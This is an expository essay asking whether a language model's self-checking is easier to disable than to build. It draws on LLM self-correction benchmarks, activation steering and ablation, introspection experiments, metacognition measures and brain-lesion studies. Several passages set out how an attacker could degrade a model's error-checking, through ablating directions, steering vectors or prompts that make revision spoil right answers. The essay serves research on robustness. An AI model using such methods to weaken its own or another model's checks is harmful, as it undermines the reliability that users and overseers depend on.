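# Why disabling a model's self-checking may be cheaper than enabling it

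## What self-checking is and how it is measured

Self-checking is a system's monitoring of its own output or internal state, together with any correction that follows. A person does it when they reread a sum and correct a digit. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text one piece at a time, and some will stop, write "wait" and redo the last step. Whether this capacity is easier to disable than to create is an open question. The answer matters to anyone who relies on a model to catch its own mistakes or wants to stop it from doing so. Brains also monitor their own work, and researchers have been interfering with that monitoring for decades.

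*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how often a model corrects errors in its own reply with how often it corrects identical errors from a user. In the simplest example, Tsui asked a model for 1 + 1 and planted the words "The answer is 3" in the model's reply. The model left the error uncorrected, but when the same wrong answer came in the user's message, it corrected it to 2. Tsui ran harder versions of this test on 14 open-source models without special training in step-by-step reasoning. The "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the success rate on errors in the model's own reply to the success rate on the same errors from a user. A score of 0 means the model handles both equally well, and 1 means it never corrects its own errors. The average was 64.5%. Adding the single word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

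So these models had a latent capacity, meaning an ability that a system has but does not use by default. Tests with planted errors probably overstate this capacity, though. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own mistakes when these were presented as someone else's. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

### Doing the task, noticing the error, repairing it

First-order performance is how well a system does the task itself, before any check. Psychologists have long distinguished it from self-knowledge. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) describes an influential scheme with an "object level", which does the task, and a "meta level", which monitors and controls the object level. In this scheme, correction is a form of control.

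A model can do a task well and still be bad at monitoring its work. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested four small models that computed sums such as 5 + 8 correctly every time. The same models tended to accept a worked solution reading "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." One of them, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, judged only about 12% of such test pairs correctly. The models were mostly comparing the two numbers in the solution with each other, so they missed errors that appeared in both places.

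A model that notices an error doesn't always correct it. *FoE* (2026) found that 67.1% of reasoning models' responses to errors in their first attempt at a solution were true corrections, 32.4% were what the paper calls fake corrections, and 0.5% were refusals to correct. In later attempts at the same problem, fake corrections and refusals outnumbered true corrections. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of the "reflections" such models write merely confirm the answer they already had, and that the share turning a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. A model writing "wait" is therefore weak evidence that its self-checking works.

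### Confidence that tracks being right

Laboratory studies typically measure self-checking by asking people how sure they are of their answers. Suppose Ana and Ben each listen for a faint tone in 200 trials, half of which contain the tone. Each answers 180 trials correctly and reports being confident in 149 of the 200.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Confident when right | 144 of 180 (80%) | 134 of 180 (74%) |
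| Confident when wrong | 5 of 20 (25%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

The upper row shows what Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call type 2 hits, and the lower row shows type 2 false alarms. Ana and Ben are equally accurate and equally confident overall, but only Ana's confidence helps predict whether an answer is right.

Turning this into a score takes three steps:

1. Measure performance on the task as d′, which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. If Ana reports 90% of the tones and also reports a tone in 10% of the silent trials, her d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56.
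2. Imagine an ideal listener whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the answer. Such a listener is still sometimes confident and wrong, because noise can sound like a tone. Find the d′ this listener would need in order to produce Ana's confidence ratings. That number is meta-d′. For Ana it comes to about 2.5, and for Ben to about zero.
3. Divide. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is metacognitive efficiency. Ana scores about 0.98 and Ben about 0. A value of 1 means that confidence uses all the available evidence, and 0.7 means that 30% of it goes missing on the way.

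The division corrects for task difficulty, since anyone's confidence looks better informed on an easy task. Someone who guesses at random cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are correct only by chance. Without the correction, a drug that only made the tone harder to hear would appear to damage self-monitoring.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 such measures on large datasets and found that the ratio depends only weakly on task performance, whereas the uncorrected measures depend on it strongly. But the ratio is noisy, with a test-retest reliability across days of only 0.42, even with 400 trials per estimate. This noise is a bigger problem for comparing different people than for comparing the same people with and without a treatment.

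Language models answering open questions need a different measure, because meta-d′ assumes a choice between two options. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) treats the probability a model assigns to its own words as its confidence, and computes what share of the uncertainty about whether its answers are correct that confidence removes. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30, and the most accurate, Gemma-2, had the least informative confidence. The ranking is sensitive to how answers are graded. An earlier version of the study put Mistral first, but it fell to third after Cacioli fixed the automatic grader, which had been missing correct answers inside longer sentences.

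### Counting restarts and repairs

Two separate quantities describe the checks that a model carries out in its text. Propensity to check is how often the model stops to re-examine its work or restart, whether or not that helps. Effectiveness of checking is how well the checks catch real errors, fix them and leave correct answers unchanged.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, measured both the propensity to restart and the effectiveness of restarts. They interfered with Llama-3.3-70B while it answered everyday questions, pushing it onto an unrelated subject, and had a second model look for explicit restarts and grade each attempt. The model restarted in 7.4% of answers, and about half of those restarts improved the answer, so 3.8% of all answers contained a successful recovery. When they also told the model to stop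 and get back on track whenever it went off topic, it restarted in 31.7% of answers, and the share of restarts that helped stayed roughly the same. The method counts only restarts that appear in words, so it misses any silent recovery.

For repairs, the counterparts of hits and false alarms are wrong answers fixed and right answers spoiled. In *REIN* (2026), a model drafted 3,201 answers and then reviewed them. The review repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). Because right drafts were much more common, spoiling 5% of them would have ruined about 123 answers, more than the 82 repaired. The repair rate also doesn't distinguish errors the review missed from errors it noticed but failed to fix.

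### Where an intervention acts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, it keeps a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it computes as it processes the input. Each layer adds to these numbers twice, first through attention and then through a small network that works on each token separately (*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, 2026). Attention consists of several heads, each of which brings in information from other tokens.

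The order of a model's layers can affect a check. In the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues examined, the heads that compare numbers sit in the lower and middle layers, but the models compute the correct sum only in the higher layers, so the check runs before there is a result to check against.

A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction is a line in that space along which some property, such as confidence, varies. The usual way to find one, described in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), is to collect activations on texts that show the property and on texts that don't, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a direction of this kind that makes a reasoning model write "Wait" more often,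 though it alone does not account for all of the model's backtracking.

Two operations on an activation x recur throughout the research. Ablation removes the contribution of a component or direction. For a direction r of length 1, *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives it as x minus its projection on r:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a number a:

x′ = x + a v

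With x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4). Steering the same point with v = (1, 0) and a = 2 gives (5, 4), and a = −2 gives (1, 4). Ablation removes however much of the property is present, so it doesn't require choosing a strength. Steering does, and McKenzie and colleagues found that weak steering did little while strong steering made the text incoherent. Zero is not always the neutral value for a property, and *SteeringSafety* (2025) includes a variant of ablation that instead sets the property to its average level in texts where it is absent.

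### Four kinds of cost

"Cheaper" has no single meaning here. The cost of an intervention has four parts:

- the knowledge it needs, such as which heads or which direction to touch
- the size of the change, from one inserted word or one direction to every weight in the network
- the data and computing that go into finding and making the change
- the damage it does to other abilities

How demanding an intervention is depends on which requirements are counted. Tsui also trained a model on 5,306 examples of error correction, which cut the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" cut it further without any training, and so took far less data and computing. But someone has to insert the word into the model's reply each time, which most closed commercial models don't let outsiders do, whereas the trained change stays in the weights.

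General damage to the model is what most easily spoils a comparison between disabling and enabling self-checking. Scrambling a model's weights requires no knowledge and almost no computing, and it stops the model from checking its work, but it also stops the model from doing everything else. A claim that self-checking is easy to disable is only interesting if the model keeps its first-order performance, meaning its performance on the tasks themselves.

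### Whether there is a separate monitor

A model can write "I made a mistake" without having a component that monitors the rest of the model. McKenzie and colleagues started an unsteered model's reply with off-topic text, and the model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. Much of what triggers a correction is apparently the text already written, which any reader could see.

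In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried to test more directly whether models can monitor their own activations. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers ran sentences about moral and immoral behaviour through a model, measured the activations along a chosen direction, and converted each measurement into a label of 0 or 1. They then showed the model sentences with their labels and asked it to label a new one. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and was highest for a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, but it fell well short of what an ideal observer could achieve. The models could also shift their activations towards a requested label, strongly when they wrote the sentence themselves and much more weakly when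 the researchers fixed the sentence. The researchers concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, dispute that reading. If the label follows the morality of the sentence, a model can predict it by reading the sentence. When they shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction, which broke the link with meaning, accuracy fell nearly to the level of always guessing the more common label. For directions fitted without moral labels, a simple classifier given only the input did about as well as the model.

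They also revisited a test by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in which a model has to report whether someone has tampered with its activations. Llama-3.1-70B could do this, but it also reported tampering when the researchers had only inserted odd instructions into the prompt. It performed near chance when asked which of the two had happened, so it seems to be sensitive to anything unusual.

Taking the two papers' results together, I don't think the shuffling control is decisive, because a direction fitted to random labels may be one of the many that Li and colleagues had already found hard to report.

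Singh and colleagues raise a more basic objection that better controls would not resolve. Everything a language model does is computation on its activations, including labeling a film review as positive, which nobody considers introspection. Introspection in the strong sense requires a second-order process, which takes another of the system's own computations as input. Showing that a model has such a process requires evidence from inside the network, such as separate circuits, or a characteristic failure in which the answer is right but the confidence is wrong. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain come close to this pattern.

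Self-checking is defined broadly here. Cacioli counts any internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones as monitoring, whether or not a distinct mechanism produces it. Having a distinct mechanism still affects how hard self-checking is to disable. Someone could in principle remove a monitor with its own circuitry without affecting the model's ability to do the task, but a monitor that shares its circuitry with the task would be hard to destroy without destroying that ability too.

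## Why breaking a check could take less than building one

Engineering, signal detection and evolutionary biology provide general reasons to expect self-checking to be easier to damage than to improve. Each reason depends on assumptions that may not hold for a brain or a language model.

### A chain of stages

To correct an error, a system has to notice that something is wrong, locate the error, interrupt what it is doing, produce a repair, and accept it in place of the original. If each of these five stages works 90% of the time and they fail independently, all five succeed in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases.

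| Change to the chain | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| One stage made perfect | 66% |
| One stage removed | 0% |

An attacker can pick whichever stage is easiest to reach, while someone building the capacity from nothing needs all five.

The table compares the sizes of two effects, though, not the effort needed to produce them. Its result also depends on the stages already working well. If a stage works with probability s, removing it lowers the correction rate by s/(1 − s) times as much as perfecting it would raise the rate. That ratio is 9 when s is 0.9, but only 1 when s is 0.5. If one stage works 10% of the time and the other four each work 90% of the time, the chain corrects 6.6% of errors. Perfecting the weak stage raises that to 66%, while removing it lowers it to zero. The models in Tsui's experiment may have had one weak stage like this, since the word "Wait" was enough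 to start corrections that they could already carry out.

The stages may not form a chain at all. In a strict chain, a model can't correct more errors than it recognises. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models their own wrong solutions to school maths problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, yet it corrected 43 of the 148 when asked to check and fix its work. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 errors but corrected only 45. When Li let Haiku verify and re-solve for up to three rounds, it corrected 90 of the 148.

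Li's explanation is that a model can correct an error without first noticing or locating it, simply by solving the problem again. The evidence for this is modest, because the detection and correction prompts differed, and a model might notice an error under one prompt that it misses under the other. Li also re-tested only wrong solutions, so the count leaves out any right answers that re-solving would have made wrong.

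A second route limits the harm from removing a single stage, but it doesn't make improvement any easier. Two independent chains like the one above would together correct 83% of errors. Removing a stage from one of them would lower that to 59%, while perfecting the same stage would raise it only to 86%, so the loss is still nine times the gain.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The chain covers only wrong answers. A check also runs on right answers, and it can spoil them. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the check. The check flags a share h of the wrong answers and repairs a share r of those it flags. It also flags a share f of the right answers and spoils a share b of those. Final accuracy is then

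A = p + (1 − p)hr − pfb

The table works this out for 100 questions, with p = 0.70, r = 0.60 and b = 0.50 throughout.

| Kind of check | h | f | Answers fixed | Answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.50 | 0.05 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 77% |
| Frequent but undiscriminating | 0.80 | 0.40 | 14.4 | 14.0 | 70% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Flags everything | 1 | 1 | 18.0 | 35.0 | 53% |

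The undiscriminating check flags 52 answers in 100, compared with 18 or 19 for the selective check. It catches more errors, but accuracy is the same as with no check. An attacker can therefore make a check useless without turning it off, by making it flag the wrong things. An observer who counts how often "wait" appears in the model's output would then see more checking than before.

Improving on 77% is harder, because lowering the threshold for flagging an answer barely helps. If doubt about right and wrong answers follows two bell curves, as in the calculation of d′, the selective check separates them by about 1.64 standard deviations. Lowering the threshold until the check flags 80% of the wrong answers would make it flag 21% of the right ones too, and accuracy would stay at 77%. The best threshold would give 78%. Raising accuracy further would require distinguishing right answers from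 wrong ones more reliably or making better repairs.

Prompts seem to change how readily a model revises its answers. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split self-correction into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones, and tried to change both in Llama-3-8B. When they simply asked each question again, the model kept 90.9% of its right answers and fixed 29.3% of its wrong ones, averaged over three benchmarks. A prompt that urged it to find errors raised the share fixed to 48.7% but cut the share kept to 67.8%. A prompt that urged confidence lowered the share fixed to 14.6% and raised the share kept to 96.2%. Raising both took fine-tuning (further training on examples). So a model's propensity to check may be about as easy to raise as to lower, and any asymmetry would lie in how effective the checking is.

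*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models answering yes/no questions about short passages. All five instructions to reconsider lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and wording that pushed models harder to switch answers spoiled more additional correct answers than it fixed wrong ones.

#### The better the system, the harder the check's job

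Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, groups the terms of the formula into a correction rate c, the share of wrong answers that become right, and a corruption rate γ, the share of right answers that become wrong. If only flagged answers change, c = hr and γ = fb. A check raises accuracy only when

c > γ · p/(1 − p)

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. The selective check above has c = 0.30 and γ = 0.025, so it raises accuracy for models below about 92% and lowers it for models above that. At 95% accuracy, a check that spoils more than 1 right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error.

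Zhang's results for 29 open-weight models show how much the effect of revision depends on a model's starting accuracy. Asking models to revise their answers lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on the yes/no questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal inference. The largest gain on the maths problems, 25.5 points, went to Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 17.4%. It corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 19.1% of its right ones to wrong. At a starting accuracy of 80%, the same two rates would have lowered its accuracy by about 8 points.

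Repeating the check doesn't remove the limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to many rounds by treating the two rates as constant. Accuracy then converges on c/(c + γ) whatever its starting value, which is 92% for the selective check and 71% for the undiscriminating one. Constant rates are a strong assumption, because errors that survive one round are likely to be harder to correct. In Li's experiment, DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and no more after that, whereas a constant rate would have corrected 49% by the third. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so this is at most a hint that the rate falls.

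The two rates also aren't fixed for a given model. In one of Reitich's tests, a model revised 357 working programs and broke 28 of them. When Reitich added material written by another model to the same request, it broke 100. Making revision worse in this way took little effort and no access to the model's internals.

Zhang tried to add discrimination from outside the model, using a small classifier that read features of the first answer and decided whether to allow a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes/no questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when every answer was revised and 86.0% with the classifier. For Qwen3-Coder on causal inference, however, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory. Building such a classifier also requires answers already marked right or wrong, whereas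 a forceful prompt requires no data.

### Random changes to a complicated system

In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher proposed a simple model of why most mutations do harm. *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon, 2014) sets out its assumptions. An organism is a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each independent trait. Fitness is highest at a single point and falls off equally in every direction from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction.

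If the organism is a distance d from the best point, the mutation helps only when it ends up closer. Let u be the fraction of the step that points towards the best point. The new squared distance is d² − 2dru + r², which is smaller than d² only if u is greater than r/(2d). In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular direction, and u varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The chance that a random change helps is therefore

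P = 1 − Φ(r√n / (2d))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The approximation holds for n above about 10. With steps a tenth as long as the distance to the best point (r/d = 0.1), the chance is 31% for n = 100 and 0.6% for n = 2,500. Very small steps help almost half the time whatever the complexity, and so do most steps in a badly adapted organism, because d is large. Tenaillon cites an experiment on viruses that infect bacteria, in which as many as 20% of mutations helped strains with extremely low fitness, while the researchers detected no helpful mutations in strains with high fitness.

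Fisher's model predicts that blind changes to a complicated, well-tuned self-check will usually make it worse. There are also many more ways to be wrong than to be right, which fits the gap experimenters have measured between suppressing a language model's answer and redirecting it to a chosen one. But people who alter language models rarely work blind, because training computes which way to move each weight. A step in a known direction can improve the system as readily as a step the other way can damage it. Fisher's model is therefore mainly about the knowledge an intervention needs.

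Random damage is also a poor model of a successful attack, since it would usually harm the model's performance on the task along with the check. An attacker who wants to disable the check without hurting task performance has to find one of the few changes that would do so, just as someone building a check has to find one of the few that would create it.

#### When random changes help

Large language models don't behave as Fisher's model predicts. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of changes that improved performance on a given task rose with model size, and on some tasks most changes helped. Fisher's formula never gives a share above 50%, so at least one of its assumptions must be false for these models. Gan and Isola suggest that pretraining, the initial training on large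 amounts of text, is a compromise between many tasks and leaves a model less good at each one than it could be. Changes that helped one task tended to hurt others.

Gan and Isola then kept the best 50 of up to 5,000 randomly altered models and let them vote on each answer, which worked about as well as standard training methods. On school maths problems, about 19 percentage points of the gain were superficial, coming from putting answers in the expected format, and about 12 came from solving problems that the original model had got wrong.

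*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced these gains, then obtained similar ones without changing the weights. Dufour and colleagues gave each copy of a model a fixed random preference for some output tokens over others, kept the copies that did best on a small test set, and combined their answers by vote. This raised OLMo-3-7B's score on a set of competition maths problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of copies with altered weights. The gains from voting are therefore weak evidence that good models lie all around the original. Dufour and colleagues don't rule this out, and Gan and Isola's count of helpful individual changes doesn't depend on voting.

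Both methods need scored examples to find out which random changes helped. Someone who only wants to cause damage can skip that step. Neither group tested self-checking, so it is unknown whether random changes would often improve it.

### Little room above a tuned system

A related argument concerns systems that some process has already optimised. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest asking of any proposed improvement to human beings "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If a small chemical change made people better at catching their errors at no cost, evolution would probably have found it. They describe three kinds of good answer:

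- The trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up 2% of body mass and uses about 20% of the body's energy, which mattered more when food was scarce. Extra mental effort is more affordable now.
- Evolution's standard differs from ours. It favoured survival and reproduction, and someone checking a proof or a tax return wants something else.
- Evolution lacked the means. A tool that was never available to it may do easily what it couldn't do at all.

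It is easier to explain why a simple change could improve self-checking in a language model than in a brain. Language models first learn to predict text written mostly by others, and later to earn rewards that may not depend on catching their own errors. *First Try Matters* found that models' reflections mostly confirm their first answers, which suggests that training has left room to improve self-checking. The effect of Tsui's one-word intervention would be very surprising if self-checking were already as good as it could be.

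The argument also explains only why a tuned system is hard to improve as a whole, not why checking itself would be harder to raise than to lower. Suppose a system divides a fixed amount of effort between doing a task and checking it, and its performance on each is the square root of the effort spent. An even split gives the highest total. Moving a fifth of all the effort from the task to the check improves checking by 0.13 and worsens the task by 0.16. Moving the same amount the other way improves the task by 0.13 and worsens checking by 0.16. Near the best balance, then, more checking lowers overall performance by the same amount as less checking.

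### When building would be cheaper

The difference in effort between building a check and breaking one shrinks if the model already has the capacity to check itself and something is suppressing it. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured how small a change can bring out an ability. It compared LoRA, a common training method that adds a small trainable correction to a model's weight matrices, with a far simpler method that learns a single vector per layer and adds it to the activations for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, average accuracy was 62.0% for the original models, 74.5% with LoRA and 74.6% with the vectors. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vectors contained about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million in the LoRA correction.

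Because the vectors are the same for every input, any difference in how the model treats different inputs must come from the original model. The same could be true of self-checking. If a model already computes whether its answer is likely to be wrong but doesn't act on the result, adding a constant vector might make it better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more likely to check. If it doesn't compute this, the vector can only make it flag more answers, whether right or wrong. When Gröger and colleagues reduced trained LoRA corrections to their constant part, the models kept 85% of the gain on ordinary tasks and 74% on tasks that followed an arbitrary rule, such as a letter cipher, that they could only have learned during the extra training. Their tasks didn't include self-correction.

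A latent capacity for self-checking only makes enabling and disabling the check similarly easy, since a vector as small as the one that turns it on might also turn it off. Disabling it would be harder only if something in the system counteracted the change.

If a self-check is a single chain of stages, breaking any stage disables it, but building it requires all of them. Redundancy is one thing that could reverse this. If a model has several independent routes to a correction, an attacker has to block them all, even though a builder needs only one that works. For example, the model might doubt its answer while computing it, notice the mistake when rereading its own text, or solve the problem again and compare the answers. Some networks also show self-repair, in which the remaining components make up for a lost one. The routes are independent only if they don't rely on the same component,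 such as one that decides whether to interrupt.

The other possible explanation is that the model's default favours checking. For example, a model might re-examine its work whenever its activation along some direction is above zero. A push of slightly more than 1 starts the check if the activation is normally −1, but if it is normally 3, stopping the check takes a push of at least 3, which is more likely to disrupt other abilities. The push needed to start or stop the check then depends on the default that training left, and a different training method could reverse which takes the larger push.

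### Three meanings of "intrinsically fragile"

People who call self-monitoring fragile may mean that damage to a few parts is enough to break it, that general damage makes it fail before the model fails at the task, or that it doesn't recover after it fails. Something can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a smoke alarm stops working when someone removes its one battery, but it may survive a fall that breaks the shelf below it, and it works again with a new battery.

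To show that removing a few components is enough to disable self-checking, researchers would have to find that self-checking collapses while performance on the task itself holds steady, and that removing random sets of the same size does much less damage to it. They would also need to test other abilities, because if removing equally few components can destroy translation or arithmetic, self-checking isn't unusual in this respect.

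Testing whether self-checking fails early requires untargeted damage, such as noise in all the weights or a night without sleep, applied in increasing doses. Self-checking should decline at doses that leave the task intact, on a measure that corrects for task performance, such as metacognitive efficiency. Even then, the number of steps could explain the result. If damage lowers the reliability of every step from 0.9 to 0.8, success on a one-step task drops from 90% to 80%, while success on a five-step correction drops from 59% to 33%. A fair test would compare self-checking with another ability that takes about as many steps. If both decline together, self-checking fails early because long processes are fragile in general.

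Researchers can observe a failure to recover only after the intervention ends. Steering is a poor test because the model returns to normal as soon as the added vector is removed. Researchers would instead need to do lasting and equal damage to self-checking and a first-order ability, then compare how much time, practice or retraining each needs to recover. Fisher's model gives some reason to expect recovery, since many possible changes would improve a system that is far from its best point. Tenaillon notes that microbiologists commonly see badly weakened bacteria acquire compensating mutations in the time it takes to grow a single colony. But those bacteria are under strong selection, and a model whose training never rewards catching errors would have no comparable pressure to regain a lost check.

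## Brain damage and temporary inactivation

Surgeons sometimes remove part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to treat a tumour or epilepsy. If a patient then does a task as well as anyone else but can no longer tell which of their answers are right, monitoring must depend on tissue that the task doesn't need. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) found this pattern for one task but not another in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*.

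### Normal perception, uninformative confidence

Fleming and colleagues tested seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, just behind the forehead. The comparison groups were 11 patients with damage to the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and 19 healthy people. In the perception task, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, one with 50 dots and the other with slightly more or fewer. They chose the circle with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. After two right answers in a row the computer made the difference one dot smaller, and after a wrong answer one dot larger, so everyone worked near the limit of their ability. In the memory task, participants studied 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then picked the studied word from each of a series of pairs and again rated their confidence. They completed 200 trials of each task.

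| | Anterior prefrontal damage | Temporal damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot judgements correct | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Average difference in dots | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Metacognitive efficiency, dots | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Metacognitive efficiency, words | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The computer adjusted the task to keep accuracy steady, so equal accuracy alone would not show that the prefrontal patients saw the dots as well as other people. But someone who saw them less well would have needed a larger difference to reach that accuracy, and the patients did not need a significantly larger one. They were also about as confident on average as everyone else, but their confidence had become a poor guide to whether a particular answer was right. Its efficiency was about half that of healthy people's for the dots and normal for the words.

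I trust the direction of the effect more than its size. Seven patients is a small group, and the 95% interval for their average efficiency on the dots runs from 0.28 to 0.64. The difference from healthy people is clear (p = 0.001), but the comparison with the temporal patients, which controls for having had brain surgery, is borderline (p = 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another). Metacognitive efficiency is also a noisy measure, as Rahnev found, and this study had only 200 trials per task.

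The lesions were large, with a median volume of about 50 cubic centimetres, or roughly 4% of a typical brain, and a mean of 98 because some were much larger. Many extended into neighbouring prefrontal areas and the white matter that connects regions. The temporal lesions had a similar median volume, 45 cubic centimetres, but did no measurable harm to monitoring, so location seems to matter as well as size. Adjusting for lesion volume, sex and IQ didn't change the result. Still, the study can't identify a small area where damage alone would be enough to disable monitoring.

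### More than one monitor

The normal results for words suggest that the damage disabled one kind of monitoring and spared another. Fleming and colleagues point out a simpler possibility, that damage to a single shared monitor might affect only confidence judgments about dots if those are more demanding. The patients also took the tests about two years after surgery on average, so other regions could have taken over monitoring memory by then.

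Older studies that Fleming and Dolan review make a single shared monitor less likely. Some tested the "feeling of knowing", in which people who can't recall an answer predict whether they would recognise it. Damage low on the inner surface of the right prefrontal cortex made these predictions less accurate but didn't impair people's confidence in answers they had already given. Another study found poor confidence judgements mainly after damage to the outer surface of the frontal lobes. A difference in difficulty between the two kinds of judgement can't easily explain these opposite patterns, although they come from separate studies with different patients.

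Several monitors make self-checking harder to destroy only if one can take over for another. In the seven prefrontal patients, confidence about words was accurate, but this evidently did not make their confidence about dots any more accurate.

### The brain wave that follows mistakes

When people press the wrong key, the voltage at electrodes on their scalp dips within about a tenth of a second. Researchers call this dip the error-related negativity, and most trace it to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. People can apparently notice their errors without it, even though it looks like an error alarm.

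Stemmer, Segalowitz and colleagues (2004) drew that conclusion in *Error detection in patients with lesions to the medial prefrontal cortex*, based on five patients whose damage included the anterior cingulate region. But Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015) say in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* that the study reported no measure of the patients' awareness. Maier and colleagues therefore measured both the wave and awareness in seven patients with damage to the rostral anterior cingulate, which lies in front of the wave's probable source. Participants pressed a key to show which way an arrowhead pointed while ignoring the arrowheads above and below it, then said whether their response was "correct" or "wrong".

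In healthy people, the voltage after errors was 9.6 microvolts lower than after correct responses. The gap was 10.6 microvolts in patients with damage outside the frontal lobes and 1.8 in patients with cingulate damage. Yet the cingulate patients recognised their errors as well as the others did. They scored 97.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 99.0 for healthy people and 97.7 for the other patients. They also corrected about as many errors as the others without being asked.

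The cingulate patients seem to have lost the benefit of noticing their mistakes. Healthy people's error rate was 3.7 percentage points lower after a mistake than after a correct response. The patients slowed down after mistakes, like everyone else, but their accuracy didn't improve. Only six patients contributed to this comparison, and the difference from the other brain-damaged group was barely significant (p = 0.049).

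The gap between the two waves shrank mainly because the voltage also dipped after correct responses, so the signal was nearly always present and carried little information. Maier and colleagues suggest that the dorsal cingulate produces the dip by default and needs information from other regions to suppress it after a correct response. The patients didn't start calling their correct responses wrong, though, so their awareness must have had another source. One proposal is that the brain keeps working on the arrowhead after the key press, arrives at the right response, and notices that it differs from the one just made. Similarly, Li's language models may have solved the problem again and so corrected errors they hadn't detected.

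#### Slower correction after cingulate damage

Modirrousta and Fellows (2008), in *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, studied five patients whose damage included the dorsal cingulate itself. In a similar arrow task, the patients corrected 66% of their errors, compared with 68% for healthy people, but they took 709 milliseconds on average to do so, compared with 223. All five were slower to correct their errors than their general slowness would explain. This is the pattern we would expect if there were both a fast and a slow route to correction and the patients had lost the fast one.

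A second task tested confidence at the moment of responding. Whenever a letter matched the one shown two letters earlier, participants were to press one key if they were certain and another if they were only somewhat certain. When they pressed by mistake, healthy participants chose the "somewhat certain" key 70% of the time and patients 14% of the time. This result is less clear than the one for dots because the patients also did worse at the task itself, making about 16 such mistakes each, compared with about one for each healthy participant. Only three patients and four healthy participants made enough mistakes to compare.

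#### Disagreements between lesion studies

Studies disagree on whether damage to the dorsal cingulate shrinks the wave. Maier and colleagues cite Swick and Turken, who found a smaller wave after such damage, and Løvstad and colleagues, who reported a completely normal wave in two patients with damage on one side of the region. The intact side may have been enough to produce it. Damage far from the cingulate can also shrink the wave. Ullsperger and von Cramon, in *The Role of Intact Frontostriatal Circuits in Error Processing*, recorded it in nine patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and in seven with damage to the outer prefrontal cortex. Maier and colleagues list both kinds of damage among those that weaken the wave, along with damage to the thalamus and to frontal white matter.

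The wave therefore behaves somewhat like the chain of stages described earlier. People have remained aware of their errors after damage to the cingulate, but not always after damage to the outer prefrontal cortex or the thalamus. This awareness may have more than one source, but those sources could still share a component.

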